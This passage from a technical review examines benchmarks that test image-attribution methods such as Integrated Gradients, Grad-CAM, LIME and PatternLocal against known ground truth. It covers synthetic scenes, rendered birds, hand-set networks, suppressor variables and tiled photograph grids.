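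They counted a map as successful if more than half of its attribution fell on the relevant objects.

| Methods | Share on relevant objects, simple rules | Share on relevant objects, complex rules |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad, Deconvnet, Guided Backpropagation | Low | Low |
| Integrated Gradients, LRP, DeepLIFT | Above 0.5 | Barely reaches 0.5 on average |
| Grad-CAM, DeepSHAP | Above 0.5 | Falls further |

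DeepSHAP combines DeepLIFT with Shapley values. Even for the simple rules, the share of attribution on the relevant object fell as the number of irrelevant objects in the image increased, although the rule stayed the same. Only one version of DeepLIFT succeeded in every group for both simple rules.

For the complex rules, the share on irrelevant objects sometimes came close to 0.5. Only one version of LRP succeeded in every group, and only for the rule that requires both boxes. An object's area affects its share, since the large box has 100 pixels and the small one has 16, but Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in the average attribution per pixel.

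Under the rule in the table, images with the large box and a B were the hardest. The ten methods came in 15 versions, 13 of which had their lowest score in this group, and most of them gave more attribution to the letter than to the box. One might object that the letter deserves some credit, since it would decide the label if the box were absent. The Shapley value shows how much. Let $u$ be the probability that the network gives to the label 0 for an entirely black image. The probability is about 1 with the box alone, 0 with the B alone and 1 with both. Averaging over the two orders in which one can add the objects gives

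$$\text{box}=\tfrac12\big[(1-u)+(1-0)\big]=1-\tfrac u2,\qquad \text{letter}=\tfrac12\big[(0-u)+(1-1)\big]=-\tfrac u2.$$

If we ignore the signs, the box's share is $1-u/2$, which is at least 0.5 for every $u$, so a map that favours the letter is wrong by this standard too.

Integrated Gradients marked essentially every object whichever rule the network had learned, so the maps looked alike and a user could not have worked out the rule from them. The drop from simple to complex rules also appeared in two larger convolutional networks, AlexNet and VGG16. Training networks to resist small adversarial changes to the image improved the gradient and SmoothGrad on simple rules, but the drop on complex rules remained.

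### Noise and baseball stadiums

Kim and colleagues repeated the experiments, replacing the black background first with random pixel values between 0 and 150, on a scale of 0 to 255, and then with photographs of baseball stadiums. The new networks learned the rules almost perfectly with the random backgrounds and reached 93 to 99 per cent accuracy with the stadium photographs.

The attribution maps were worse on noise backgrounds than on black ones, and worst on photographs. On stadium backgrounds, the share of attribution that fell on the relevant objects was far below 0.5 in every method's worst group, even for simple rules. Complex rules still scored lower than simple ones, but the difference was smaller than on black backgrounds. Kim and colleagues conclude that the scores on black backgrounds are roughly an optimistic upper bound for realistic images.

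Worse attribution may not explain the whole drop. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline cannot mark a black background, even if the network uses it, but they can mark a photographic one. A stadium in the background can also shift the class score slightly without changing the predicted class, and a map that shows this influence is correct.

### Removing parts of a bird

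With group accuracy, the designer decides in advance which objects should matter. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, let the network's response decide. They rendered artificial birds that share a neutral body but differ in their beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. With 4 beaks, 3 kinds of eyes, 4 kinds of feet, 9 tails and 6 pairs of wings, there are 2,592 combinations, from which they drew 50 species at random. The importance of part $j$ is the fall in the score of the bird's species $c$ when they render the scene again without that part:

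$$g_j=f_c(x)-f_c(x\text{ without part }j).$$

If the score is 12 for the complete bird, 7 without the tail and 11 without the beak, the tail's importance is 5 and the beak's is 1. The image with a part removed shows whatever was behind that part, so there is no black patch. If the network had been trained only on complete birds, a bird without a tail would still be unlike its training images, so Hesse and colleagues removed up to five parts at random from half of those images. A bird with missing parts may fit several species, and the training treated all of those species as equally correct.

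Random objects surround each bird, and the lighting and viewpoint vary. When the researchers removed all five parts of the bird, the network did no better than guessing, so the rest of the picture contained no usable information about the species. They also measured each network's background independence, which is the share of background objects whose removal lowers the class score by less than 5 per cent. It was 0.99 or higher for every network except B-cos, which is designed to be easier to explain and scored 0.87.

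Unlike accuracy, this measure would detect a background object that raises the score without changing the answer. But it counts only decreases in the score. It would miss an object that lowers the score by 20 per cent, because removing that object raises the score. It would also miss several objects that each contribute 4 per cent, even if their combined effect were large.

Hesse and colleagues also tried textured bird parts and real photographs as backgrounds. They found that the networks learned to ignore these distractions and that the analysis was "largely unaffected", so they kept the simpler scenes. They give no figures for this comparison.

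This seems to conflict with the large drop Kim and colleagues saw on stadiums, but the two benchmarks treat background attribution differently. Suppose a map gives 6 units to the tail, 3 to the wings and 1 to the beak, and a photographic background adds 20 units scattered over the scenery. The bird's share of the attribution falls from 1 to 0.33, which SMERF would count as a failure. But the parts still rank in the same order, and most of the bird scores depend on comparisons between parts. The networks also differed, since Hesse and colleagues started from networks pre-trained on ImageNet.

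### What the bird scores measure

Hesse and colleagues compute three scores for each map by adding up the attribution inside each part, with a small margin for its edges.

- **Completeness** is high if the map marks enough parts to identify the species and leaves out unimportant parts and background objects.
- **Correctness** compares the map's ranking of the parts with the ranking by removal. If $\bar\rho$ is the average rank correlation between the two, the score is $\tfrac12+\tfrac12\bar\rho$, so an unrelated ranking gets 0.5.
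- **Contrastivity** uses two other species that each share a different pair of parts with the bird. The map for each species should favour the parts that the bird shares with it. Guessing gets 0.5.

The next table shows correctness and contrastivity for four methods on two convolutional networks and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. RISE hides random parts of the image many times and records how the output changes.

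| Method | Correctness, VGG16 | Correctness, ResNet-50 | Correctness, ViT-B/16 | Contrastivity, VGG16 | Contrastivity, ResNet-50 | Contrastivity, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| RISE | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Gradient times input | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

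The best method for correctness differs by network, so a ranking from one network may not hold for another. Integrated Gradients had the best average among the methods that work with any network. The highest average among all 24 combinations of network and method was 0.90, with BagNet as the network. An attribution map suits BagNet well because it evaluates small patches of the image separately and adds up the results.

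Correctness was the main weakness of nearly all the combinations. The highest score in the study, 0.79, corresponds to a rank correlation of only 0.58, and the ResNet-50 scores in the table correspond to correlations between 0.08 and 0.18. The methods often found the important parts but did not order them reliably. Hesse and colleagues add that a map may be too crude a description of the network.

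The removal measure itself may also be inaccurate. Suppose the tail and the wings each provide enough evidence for a score of 6, and the network takes the larger of the two. Removing either part leaves the score at 6, so both have an importance of zero, although the network gets its whole score from them. The Shapley value would give each part an importance of 3. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that removing parts one at a time assumes the network processes each part separately, which may not be true.

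The benchmark remains in use. The similarity-based network in *SIC* (2025) scored 0.97 for completeness and 0.95 for contrastivity, but only 0.72 for correctness. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) applies the same protocol to variants of Integrated Gradients, and *FunnyNodules* (2025) tests correctness and contrastivity on customizable synthetic medical data.

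### Silhouettes, curves and tables

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the removal test beyond colour pictures in 2026. They turned the birds into white silhouettes on black, which left 47 species because some had differed only in colour. They then converted each silhouette into a time series of up to 1,251 steps by tracing its outline and recording the distance from a fixed centre. Removing a wing from the silhouette changes the corresponding part of the time series.

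For tables, they used three features with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The label is 1 if

$$0.5\sin\tfrac{\pi x_1}{2}+0.25\sin\tfrac{\pi x_2}{2}+0.125\sin\tfrac{\pi x_3}{2}>0.6.$$

When the feature is a number in a table, the researchers lower it by one step and record the change in the network's output, because there is no background to reveal by removing it.

The comparison covered nine methods, counting separately two versions of T-SHAP, a variant of SHAP for time series. LORE derives local rules from the model's outputs for similar inputs. The scores measure how much each method's map overlaps with the removal-based ground truth, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical maps.

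| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| T-SHAP, windows | – | 0.424 | – |
| T-SHAP, regions of interest | – | 0.386 | – |
| LORE | – | – | 0.784 |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that no method is reliable on all three kinds of data. Their models were less accurate than those in the other benchmarks, with F1 scores of 0.89 for silhouettes, 0.63 for time series and 0.98 for tables. They argue that the lower accuracy does not matter, because removal measures what the model responds to even when its answer is wrong. Removal has an advantage here over group accuracy, which reveals little about a network that has not learned the rule.

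The gradient's near-perfect score on tables has a simpler explanation than reliability. For a small step $h$, calculus gives

$$f(x)-f(x\text{ with }x_j\text{ lowered by }h)\approx h\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j},$$

so the ground truth is almost the gradient itself. Integrated Gradients measures the change from a baseline of zero, and the two can disagree completely. At $x=(1,\,0.5,\,0.5)$, lowering $x_1$ by one step reduces the weighted sum by about 0.00006, and lowering $x_2$ reduces it by about 0.0028, so $x_2$ seems 45 times as important. Setting the features to zero instead reduces the sum by 0.5 for $x_1$ and 0.18 for $x_2$, so $x_1$ seems almost three times as important. *XAI-Units*, which also uses models with known formulas, defines the true attributions relative to a baseline. A method's rank on a table can therefore depend on which definition the benchmark uses.

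The silhouette results depend on the measure used to compare the maps. LIME had the lowest overlap but was the best at separating important pixels from randomly chosen ones, scoring 0.93 where 0.5 is chance. The gradient scored 0.50. LIME works with superpixels, which separate a white bird from a black background almost automatically, so it can find the bird without identifying which part matters. KernelSHAP's poor results may be due to its settings. It used only 25 samples per silhouette, and on the time series it treated every step as a separate feature.

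### A network with hand-set weights

In AttributionLab, Zhang and colleagues build the network themselves instead of training it, so they don't have to work out what it has learned. Its task is to identify the colour with the most pixels. Each image has four patches of different colours on a dark grey background, RGB (20, 20, 20).

The network first has to recognize a colour, which means checking three whole numbers. The function

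$$I_{>i}(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big)$$

is 1 if the whole number $x$ is greater than $i$ and 0 otherwise. To detect the number 5, the network computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(I_{>4}(x)-I_{>5}(x))$. This is $1-0=1$ for $x=5$, $0-0=0$ for $x=4$ and $1-1=0$ for $x=6$. Three such detectors, one each for red, green and blue, identify a colour. Further layers count its pixels, and the count is the score for that colour.

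Each pixel of a colour adds exactly 1 to that colour's score, so we know which pixels the network uses and how much each one matters. The ground truth is 1 for pixels of the winning colour, 0 for the background, and −1 for pixels of the other colours, because those lower the winning colour's probability.

Zhang and colleagues measured agreement with an F1 score, which combines the share of the attribution that falls on the right pixels with the share of the right pixels that the map finds. A method fails if it scores below 0.5, which shows that it is not faithful for every network of this kind. Passing proves much less, because the method might still fail on another network.

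Several results turned on settings that users often leave at their defaults:

- Integrated Gradients failed with the usual black baseline but passed with the true background colour, although the two are hard to tell apart by eye.
- LIME passed or failed depending on the program that divided the image into superpixels.
- DeepSHAP found the right pixels but often confused those that supported the answer with those that counted against it.
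- Grad-CAM passed when the researchers considered only supporting pixels and blurred the ground truth to match its coarse maps.

Integrated Gradients was also sensitive to its baseline on CLEVR-XAI.

A network built this way is simpler than a trained one, and each of its detectors responds to a single value, with a sharp peak there. The gradient is undefined at the peak, so the result the software returns depends on its convention. Trained networks rarely have such peaks exactly at the values of the data, so a gradient-based method could fail on this network and still work on ordinary ones. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their network does not fully resemble a trained one and that they have not covered transformers.

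### How the checks compare

| Check | What it proves | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on every group | Which objects change the answer | The groups vary every feature that matters, and the network does not combine them in an unexpected way |
| Removal | How much the score changes without a certain part | The altered image is familiar to the network, and parts have separate effects |
| Hand-set weights | Exactly what the network computes | Methods behave similarly on trained networks |

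Measuring accuracy for each group gets harder as the number of features grows, since ten features that can each be present or absent make 1,024 groups. Removal needs only one extra image per part, and it works with any trained network if the researcher can produce a convincing picture without the part. Yang and Kim ran a removal test of this kind when they compared scenes with and without a pasted dog. Setting weights by hand is practical only for tasks that a person can program.

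The checks can disagree about the same image. Under the SMERF rule in the table above, a picture with the large box and an A has the label 0. The expected map marks the large box, because the box makes the letter irrelevant. But removing either object leaves the label at 0, because the remaining object also gives 0, so neither object is important if importance is measured by the effect of removal. Setting the weights by hand would not resolve this disagreement, because a researcher who knew every step of the computation would still have to choose between the object that the rule uses and the objects whose removal changes the answer.

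## Background pixels that help the model without predicting the label

A network can benefit from a background that carries no information about the label. The simplest case has two pixels, one on the object and one on the background. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let $n$ be the brightness of the light in the scene, which is unrelated to the label. The light affects both pixels, but only the object pixel also depends on the label:

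$$x_1=y+n,\qquad x_2=n.$$

The model $x_1-x_2$ always equals $y$. Suppose $n$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. A model with only the object pixel $x_1$ does best by using its sign, which is right 63 per cent of the time. A model with only the background pixel $x_2$ is right half of the time, no better than guessing. The best model therefore has to use $x_2$, although $x_2$ does not predict $y$ on its own. Researchers call such a feature a suppressor variable, because the model uses it to suppress noise in another feature.

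In the earlier derivation, a background independent of the object as it appears in the image added nothing once the object was known. Here the two are not independent, because both pixels contain $n$.

For $y=1$ and $n=3$, the object pixel is 4 and the background pixel is 3. Gradient times input gives them attributions of 4 and −3. These add up to the correct output of 1, but $3/7$, or 43 per cent, of the absolute attribution is on the background. This share depends on the light. At $n=0$ the background gets none of the attribution, and at $n=-1$ the object pixel is zero, so the background gets all of it.

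Martin and Haufe (2026) give a medical example in *cc-Shapley*. A doctor tests a patient for diabetes by measuring blood glucose after the patient has eaten breakfast. The reading is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus some noise. A reading of 129 suggests diabetes after 10 grams of carbohydrate and no diabetes after 110 grams. A model needs the carbohydrate intake to interpret the reading, even though breakfast has no connection with diabetes in this example. A high carbohydrate intake then gets a Shapley value that counts against diabetes, which a reader could take to mean that a large breakfast protects against the disease.

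### Which methods credit the suppressor

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived formulas for a more general case, in which the noise in the two pixels has standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$. The best linear model weights the pixels in the ratio

$$w_1:w_2=1:-c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}.$$

The suppressor's weight is zero only if the noise is uncorrelated, and it can be larger than the object pixel's weight. If $c=0.9$ and the noise is three times as strong in the object pixel as in the suppressor, the suppressor's weight is 2.7 times as large as the object pixel's.

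The next table applies several methods to the original example with $y=1$ and $n=3$.

| Method | Object pixel | Background pixel | Background's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 | 50% |
| Gradient times input | 4 | −3 | 43% |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of zero | 4 | −3 | 43% |
| Deletion of the pixel | 10 | 9 | 47% |
| Conditional Shapley value | 0.71 | 0.29 | 29% |
| Pattern | 1 | 0 | 0% |

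The deletion row gives the average rise in the model's squared error over all images when the tester sets the pixel to zero. The conditional Shapley value compares the model's expected output with and without knowledge of each pixel. Pattern, an older method for linear models, computes the covariance between each pixel and the model's output over the whole dataset. The output here is $y$, which is unrelated to $n$, so Pattern gives the background pixel zero.

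Deleting the suppressor hurts the model almost as much as deleting the object pixel, so a map that marks both does well on the perturbation tests described earlier. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that perturbation tests share the limitations of the methods they are supposed to check.

### When pasted images contain suppressors

An image has suppressors of this kind if some of the background's variation also gets into the object's pixels. The opaque pasting recommended earlier mostly prevents this, unless the designer softens the object's edges or matches its brightness to the scene. Subtracting each image's average brightness before training can also create suppressors, because the background affects that average.

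Blending creates suppressors if the background is smooth. Suppose a designer adds a faint shape to random noise. If the noise is independent at every pixel, a pixel beside the shape gives no information about the noise within it. If the designer first smooths the noise with a Gaussian filter of width $\sigma$, the noise at two pixels a distance $d$ apart has correlation

$$c=e^{-d^2/4\sigma^2}.$$

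With $\sigma=10$, pixels that are 10 apart have a correlation of $c=0.78$. A network can remove $c^2$, or 61 per cent, of the noise variance from a pixel on the shape by subtracting the right multiple of a background pixel 10 away.

Photographs contain natural suppressors, such as lighting, weather and objects that partly hide the one to be recognized, all of which Haufe and colleagues list. Swapping backgrounds during training can therefore remove useful information. If the object comes from a scene with light $n$ and the new background from one with unrelated light $n'$, the model can no longer use the background to correct for the light on the object. In the two-pixel example, this would lower the best possible accuracy from 100 to 63 per cent, even though the original background never predicted the label.

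### Tetris shapes on smoothed noise

*XAI-TRIS* tests attribution methods on images with suppressors. Its classes depend on tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from the game Tetris, in greyscale images of 64 by 64 pixels. The researchers combined shape and background in two ways:

$$x=\alpha\,R(Ha)+(1-\alpha)\,G\eta\qquad\text{(additive)}$$

$$x=\big(1-\alpha\,R(Ha)\big)\cdot G\eta\qquad\text{(multiplicative)}$$

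Here $a$ is the shape, $H$ blurs its edges slightly, and $R$ moves and rotates it in one of the tasks. The random noise is $\eta$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the shape. $G$ leaves the noise unchanged for a white-noise background and applies the filter with $\sigma=10$ for a smoothed one. A third version replaces the noise with ImageNet photographs.

| Task | Formula | What determines the class |
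|---|---|---|
| Linear | Additive | A T near the top left or an L near the bottom right |
| Multiplicative | Multiplicative | The same |
| Moving shapes | Additive | A T or an L at a random position and rotation |
| XOR | Additive | Whether the T and the L change the brightness in the same direction or in opposite directions |

Each combination of task and background has 40,000 images. The researchers trained a convolutional network and a simpler fully connected one on every task, and a linear model on the linear task. They tested sixteen attribution methods and four baselines that ignore the model: two edge filters (Sobel and Laplace), random numbers and the image itself. The correct region is the shape's pixels. In the linear and multiplicative tasks, it includes both possible positions, because a shape's absence is also evidence.

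They used mass accuracy and a score based on the earth mover's distance, which measures how far the attribution would have to move to match the correct region. Unlike mass accuracy, this score penalizes attribution far from the shape more than attribution just outside it.

In most cases the maps were worse on smoothed noise than on white noise. The drop was clearest in mass accuracy for moving shapes, though the paper plots the scores without giving averages. On smoothed noise, the Laplace filter beat nearly all the methods for both moving shapes and XOR. No attribution method was best overall, and networks with similar accuracy often had very different maps.

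The researchers attribute the drop to suppressors, but they also changed the strength of the shape to keep the tasks solvable:

| Task and model | White noise: $\alpha$ | White noise: accuracy | Smoothed noise: $\alpha$ | Smoothed noise: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, linear model | 0.03 | 89.7% | 0.02 | 100.0% |
| Multiplicative, convolutional | 0.64 | 100.0% | 0.04 | 98.5% |
| Moving shapes, convolutional | 0.575 | 100.0% | 0.375 | 100.0% |
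| XOR, convolutional | 0.1 | 100.0% | 0.1 | 100.0% |

The linear model was more accurate on smoothed noise even though the shape was fainter, which is good evidence that it used neighbouring pixels to cancel the noise. But the moving shapes were also fainter on smoothed noise, and this could account for part of the drop in mass accuracy. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* later avoided this problem by keeping $\alpha$ at 0.2 while gradually replacing white noise with smoothed noise in small XOR images. All the methods got worse except PatternLocal, which the paper introduces.

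The Laplace filter succeeds partly because smoothed noise has almost no edges, so a filter that marks edges finds the shape easily. The result still shows that these methods add little on such images.

### PatternLocal

Pattern gives the suppressor zero in a linear model, but an image classifier is nonlinear and may use different pixels in different images. PatternLocal applies the same idea to the neighbourhood of a single image $x_\star$:

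1. Describe the image by a list of features $h(x)$, which can be its pixels or the average values of superpixels.
2. Use a method such as LIME to fit a linear model with weights $w$ that imitates the network near $x_\star$.
3. Collect training images and give more weight to those that resemble $x_\star$.
4. For each of them, compute the linear model's output, $\tilde y=w^\top h(x)$.
5. Score each feature by how closely it varies with that output:

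$$a_j=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}\big(h_j(x),\tilde y\big)}{\operatorname{Var}(\tilde y)+\lambda},$$

where the covariance and variance use the weights from step 3 and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the result stable. The researchers use $\tilde y$ instead of the true label because the label would explain the task and not the network.

The PatternLocal paper illustrates its method with three features, $x_1=s_1+d$, $x_2=s_2-d$ and $x_3=d$, where the class depends on whether $s_1$ and $s_2$ have the same sign. The best model computes $(x_1-x_3)(x_2+x_3)$, using the suppressor $x_3$ to cancel $d$. If $s_1=1$, $s_2=2$ and $d=3$, the gradient of this product is $(2,1,-1)$, so the suppressor receives a quarter of the absolute attribution. PatternLocal changes the scores to $(2,1,0)$.

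The proof uses the covariances of the whole dataset, but step 3 changes them, which matters if the neighbourhood is narrow. Suppose $y$ in the two-pixel example also follows a normal distribution, with variance 1, and step 3 weights the images with a Gaussian function of their distance from $x_\star$. The suppressor gets 8 per cent of the absolute attribution when the Gaussian has a width of 10, 33 per cent when the width is 3, and 47 per cent when it is 1, close to the 50 per cent of the plain gradient. Widening the neighbourhood reduces the suppressor's share but makes the explanation less specific to the image.

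The researchers chose the width and other settings that gave the best match to the true masks on a separate set of images. They tuned the rival methods the same way where those had settings, so the comparison is reasonably fair. But a user with ordinary photographs has no such masks to tune with.

On the XAI-TRIS images, PatternLocal was clearly the best method for XOR and for moving shapes on white noise. For moving shapes on smoothed noise, it beat the other attribution methods, but the edge filters did as well or better. In the example maps, PatternLocal's advantage was most visible on white noise, which has no suppressors to remove, so part of the improvement must come from something else, perhaps combining information from many training images.

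The second test used brain scans of healthy adults with three to five artificial lesions in each image. The network had to tell round lesions from irregular ones. PatternLocal and LIME used superpixels here because there were only 2,500 training images, with 16,384 pixels each. The table gives the distance score, for which lower is better, and the share of attribution on the lesions.

| Method | Distance, whole map | Share on lesions, whole map | Distance, values above 0.9 | Share on lesions, values above 0.9 |
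|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 3% | 0.102 | 17% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 3% | 0.196 | 2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 11% | 0.166 | 46% |
| Gradient | 0.124 | 7% | 0.171 | 20% |
| Laplace filter | 0.131 | 4% | 0.185 | 0% |

With the whole map, PatternLocal did worse than every method except LIME. When the researchers kept only values above 0.9, PatternLocal had the best distance score. Integrated Gradients still placed far more of its attribution on the lesions, though its results varied greatly from image to image. These figures do not support the paper's conclusion that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods on both benchmarks. Superpixels explain some of the weakness, since even a correctly chosen patch places attribution on healthy tissue if it extends beyond the lesion.

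It is also unclear how much suppression the scans contain. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *EXACT*, describe the lesions as multiplied into the scan, so the tissue underneath still affects their brightness and the surrounding pixels help to cancel that effect. The formula in the PatternLocal paper instead replaces the tissue inside the lesion with a constant value, which would leave little for a suppressor to cancel, except perhaps at blurred edges.

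PatternLocal needs representative training images, which a hospital may be unable to share. It also assumes that a feature has a similar meaning in all of them. This is plausible for brain scans taken from the same angle, but the same pixel could show grass in one photograph and a face in another.

As another possible remedy, *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) tests transformations that turn the pixels into uncorrelated features with equal variance. In a linear model with such features, each weight is proportional to the covariance between the feature and the output, so the weights and Pattern agree. But each new feature generally mixes several pixels, so it is less clear which part of the image its score belongs to.

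### Should a suppressor get attribution?

XAI-TRIS counts attribution to suppressors as an error. Haufe and colleagues defend this with the statistical association property, which says that a method may give a feature importance only if the feature has a statistical link to the label. The alternative is to require a map to show whatever the model uses. These two standards correspond to data ground truth and model ground truth, which differ here because the model uses more than the pixels linked to the label.

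The same map can pass by one standard and fail by the other. The next table gives the intersection over union (IoU) between the marked pixels and each version of the correct region, where a pixel is marked if its score is non-zero.

| Map | Scores for object and background | IoU with pixels linked to the label | IoU with pixels the model uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 4, −3 | 0.5 | 1 |
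| Pattern | 1, 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Haufe and colleagues argue that people who read these maps usually assume that highlighted features are linked to the label. A doctor who sees that a model relies on healthy tissue may reject it, even if the model only used the tissue to correct the brightness of the scan. A hiring model may give weight to an applicant's sex in order to remove its influence from another feature, and an auditor who saw only that weight could wrongly conclude that the model discriminates. The argument is even stronger for scientific discovery, because a map that highlights breakfast doesn't help a researcher find the causes of diabetes.

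They also question whether the model "uses" a suppressor. If the light in the two-pixel scene changes, $x_1$ and $x_2$ change together and the output stays the same, but if someone edits $x_2$ alone, the output changes. Suppose the object receives light $n=3$ but the background is in stronger sunlight, with $n'=5$. For $y=1$ the model computes $4-5=-1$ and gets the label wrong. A developer would want to know about this weakness, and a map that assigns zero to the background would hide it. I think this is the best reason to include suppressors in a map meant for debugging.

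Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer may want a list of every feature the model uses, for instance to remove those it doesn't use, but they hold that no single explanation can serve the developer, the doctor and the auditor at once. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) similarly argue that the right choice of explanation depends on the application. In their examples, a person refused a loan needs to know what the lender's model responded to, while a biologist wants to know which genes are related to a disease.

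Chen and colleagues frame the choice as one between two kinds of Shapley value. The interventional kind changes features independently of one another and, as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) explains, credits only features that the model uses. The observational kind accounts for the correlations in the data. Neither satisfies the condition of Haufe and colleagues. In the two-pixel example, the suppressor's interventional value is −3 and its observational value is 0.29, so even the observational kind, which is "true to the data", does not remove suppressors.

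Two papers support keeping the questions apart. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) considers two models that predict a phenomenon equally well, only one of which shares the phenomenon's structure. A faithful explanation describes each model correctly, but a scientist cannot tell from it which model has the right structure. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that even faithfulness to the model has no single meaning, and that evaluators should justify their criterion by the purpose of the explanation. Its case study is the notice that gives a person the reasons for an adverse decision.

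Applied strictly, the statistical condition would also forbid attribution to any pixel in the XOR task. In this task, the T is equally likely to be bright or dark in both classes, and so is the L. No single pixel of either shape is therefore associated with the label, although the two shapes together determine it. XAI-TRIS avoids this problem by also accepting pixels that are associated with the label "by construction".

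That exception depends on knowing how the images were made, as an example with two black-or-white pixels shows. One designer draws a label $y$ and a background value $n$ by separate coin flips, sets $x_2=n$, and makes $x_1$ white only if $y$ and $n$ differ. Here $x_2$ is a suppressor. Another designer chooses both pixels by coin flips and defines the label by whether they differ, which makes $x_2$ half of the pattern that defines the class. Both designers produce the same labelled images in the same proportions, so no method that has only the data and the network can give $x_2$ no credit in the first case and half the credit in the second.

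Martin and Haufe conclude that an attribution method needs causal knowledge. Their version of the Shapley value measures a feature's importance as if someone had set the other features by hand. Setting the glucose reading by hand breaks its connection with breakfast, so breakfast gets an importance of zero. The method requires a diagram of what causes what, which is available for a synthetic dataset but rarely for the pixels of a photograph.

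### When the map follows neither standard

Both sides assume that attribution to a suppressor reflects something the network has learned. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs and a translucent watermark. In one training set, the watermark appeared on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats, so it helped to predict the label. In another, it appeared on half of each, so it could only be a suppressor. The network might still detect the watermark in order to remove its effect on the fur underneath. A third set had no watermarks.

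The networks clearly learned different things. Clark and colleagues measured the probability that a network ranks a random dog above a random cat. Networks trained with the informative watermark scored 0.92 on test images like their training images, but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals. Networks trained on the balanced set scored 0.89 on both kinds of test image.

The maps hardly reflected this difference. For five attribution methods, Clark and colleagues calculated the ratio of the average attribution in the watermark's area to the average over the whole image. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45 per cent of the variation in this ratio, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained at most 3 per cent. The maps resembled the output of an edge filter, and the watermark got much less attribution when the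 researchers encoded bright pixels as small numbers instead of large ones.

Some of the attribution may be correct by the model-use standard. Networks trained without watermarks scored 0.90 on clean images and 0.87 when half of the test images had one, so the unfamiliar watermark affected their outputs. But the informative watermark had a much larger effect on predictions, and a map that accurately reflected the network should have shown this difference. A highlighted background pixel may therefore be a predictor of the label, a suppressor, or just a conspicuous part of the picture, and these maps do not reliably distinguish the three.

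## Tests that keep real photographs, and whether synthetic results carry over

Most of the tests described so far use shapes, pasted objects or computer renderings. An attribution method might do well on such images and fail on photographs, or the reverse. Some researchers argue that results on simple images predict results on photographs. Others have designed tests that use photographs without assuming that the network relies only on the object.

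### From easy tests to hard ones

Kim and colleagues call consistent success on controlled images a "stepping stone" to success in realistic settings. If a method cannot find the one relevant box on a black background, it is unlikely to find the relevant part of a crowded photograph. On this view, an easy test can provide strong evidence against a method but little evidence for it.

A success on synthetic images did not carry over to real x-rays in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019). The paper averaged Integrated Gradients maps over 500 test images from each of several datasets, separately for correct and incorrect predictions. The two averages clearly differed on a synthetic dataset but showed no obvious difference on real x-rays. Averaging may have hidden some differences, since it blurs any feature whose position varies between x-rays.

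The argument that a method which fails on simple synthetic images will also fail on photographs assumes that the synthetic images pose no difficulty of their own. This assumption can be wrong for Grad-CAM, whose map of an image 224 pixels wide often has only 7 by 7 cells, each covering 32 pixels. A shape 16 pixels wide is smaller than one cell, so much of its attribution spills onto the background. An object 160 pixels wide in a photograph spans five cells, so the spill affects the result far less.

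It is also hard to tell by eye which images are easy for an attribution method. All 13 methods that Miró-Nicolau and colleagues tested scored higher on varied textures than on a single wood texture. A failure on simple images therefore predicts failure on photographs only if both contain its cause. A shared cause is plausible for the methods that marked every object in Kim and colleagues' images, regardless of which ones the network used, because photographs also contain many objects. It is less plausible for a method that fails because the shapes are tiny.

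### Photographs in a grid

The grid pointing game, which Böhle, Fritz and Schiele introduced in 2021, tiles several photographs of different classes into one image. The tester computes the attribution map for one class and measures the share of positive attribution that falls on that class's tile. In a two-by-two grid, a uniform map scores 0.25.

The whole tile counts as correct, including its background. For the earlier classifier that relied mostly on the grass, an exact map scores 1.00 instead of 0.30 if the other tiles contain no evidence for "cow". The edge detector's score drops from 0.90 to about 0.25 because it marks edges in all four photographs.

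Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, ran this test on two convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. To keep evidence for one class out of the other tiles, they used only photographs that the network classified with at least 99 per cent confidence. This filter helps, but it doesn't guarantee that the other tiles are free of such evidence. Suppose a photograph of a sheep on grass gets a score of 15 for "sheep", 10 for "cow" and very little for anything else. The network is 99.3 per cent confident in "sheep", although the grass may account for much of the score for "cow". If this photograph shares a grid with one of a cow on grass, a correct map for "cow" would mark the grass in both and lose points for marking it in the sheep photograph.

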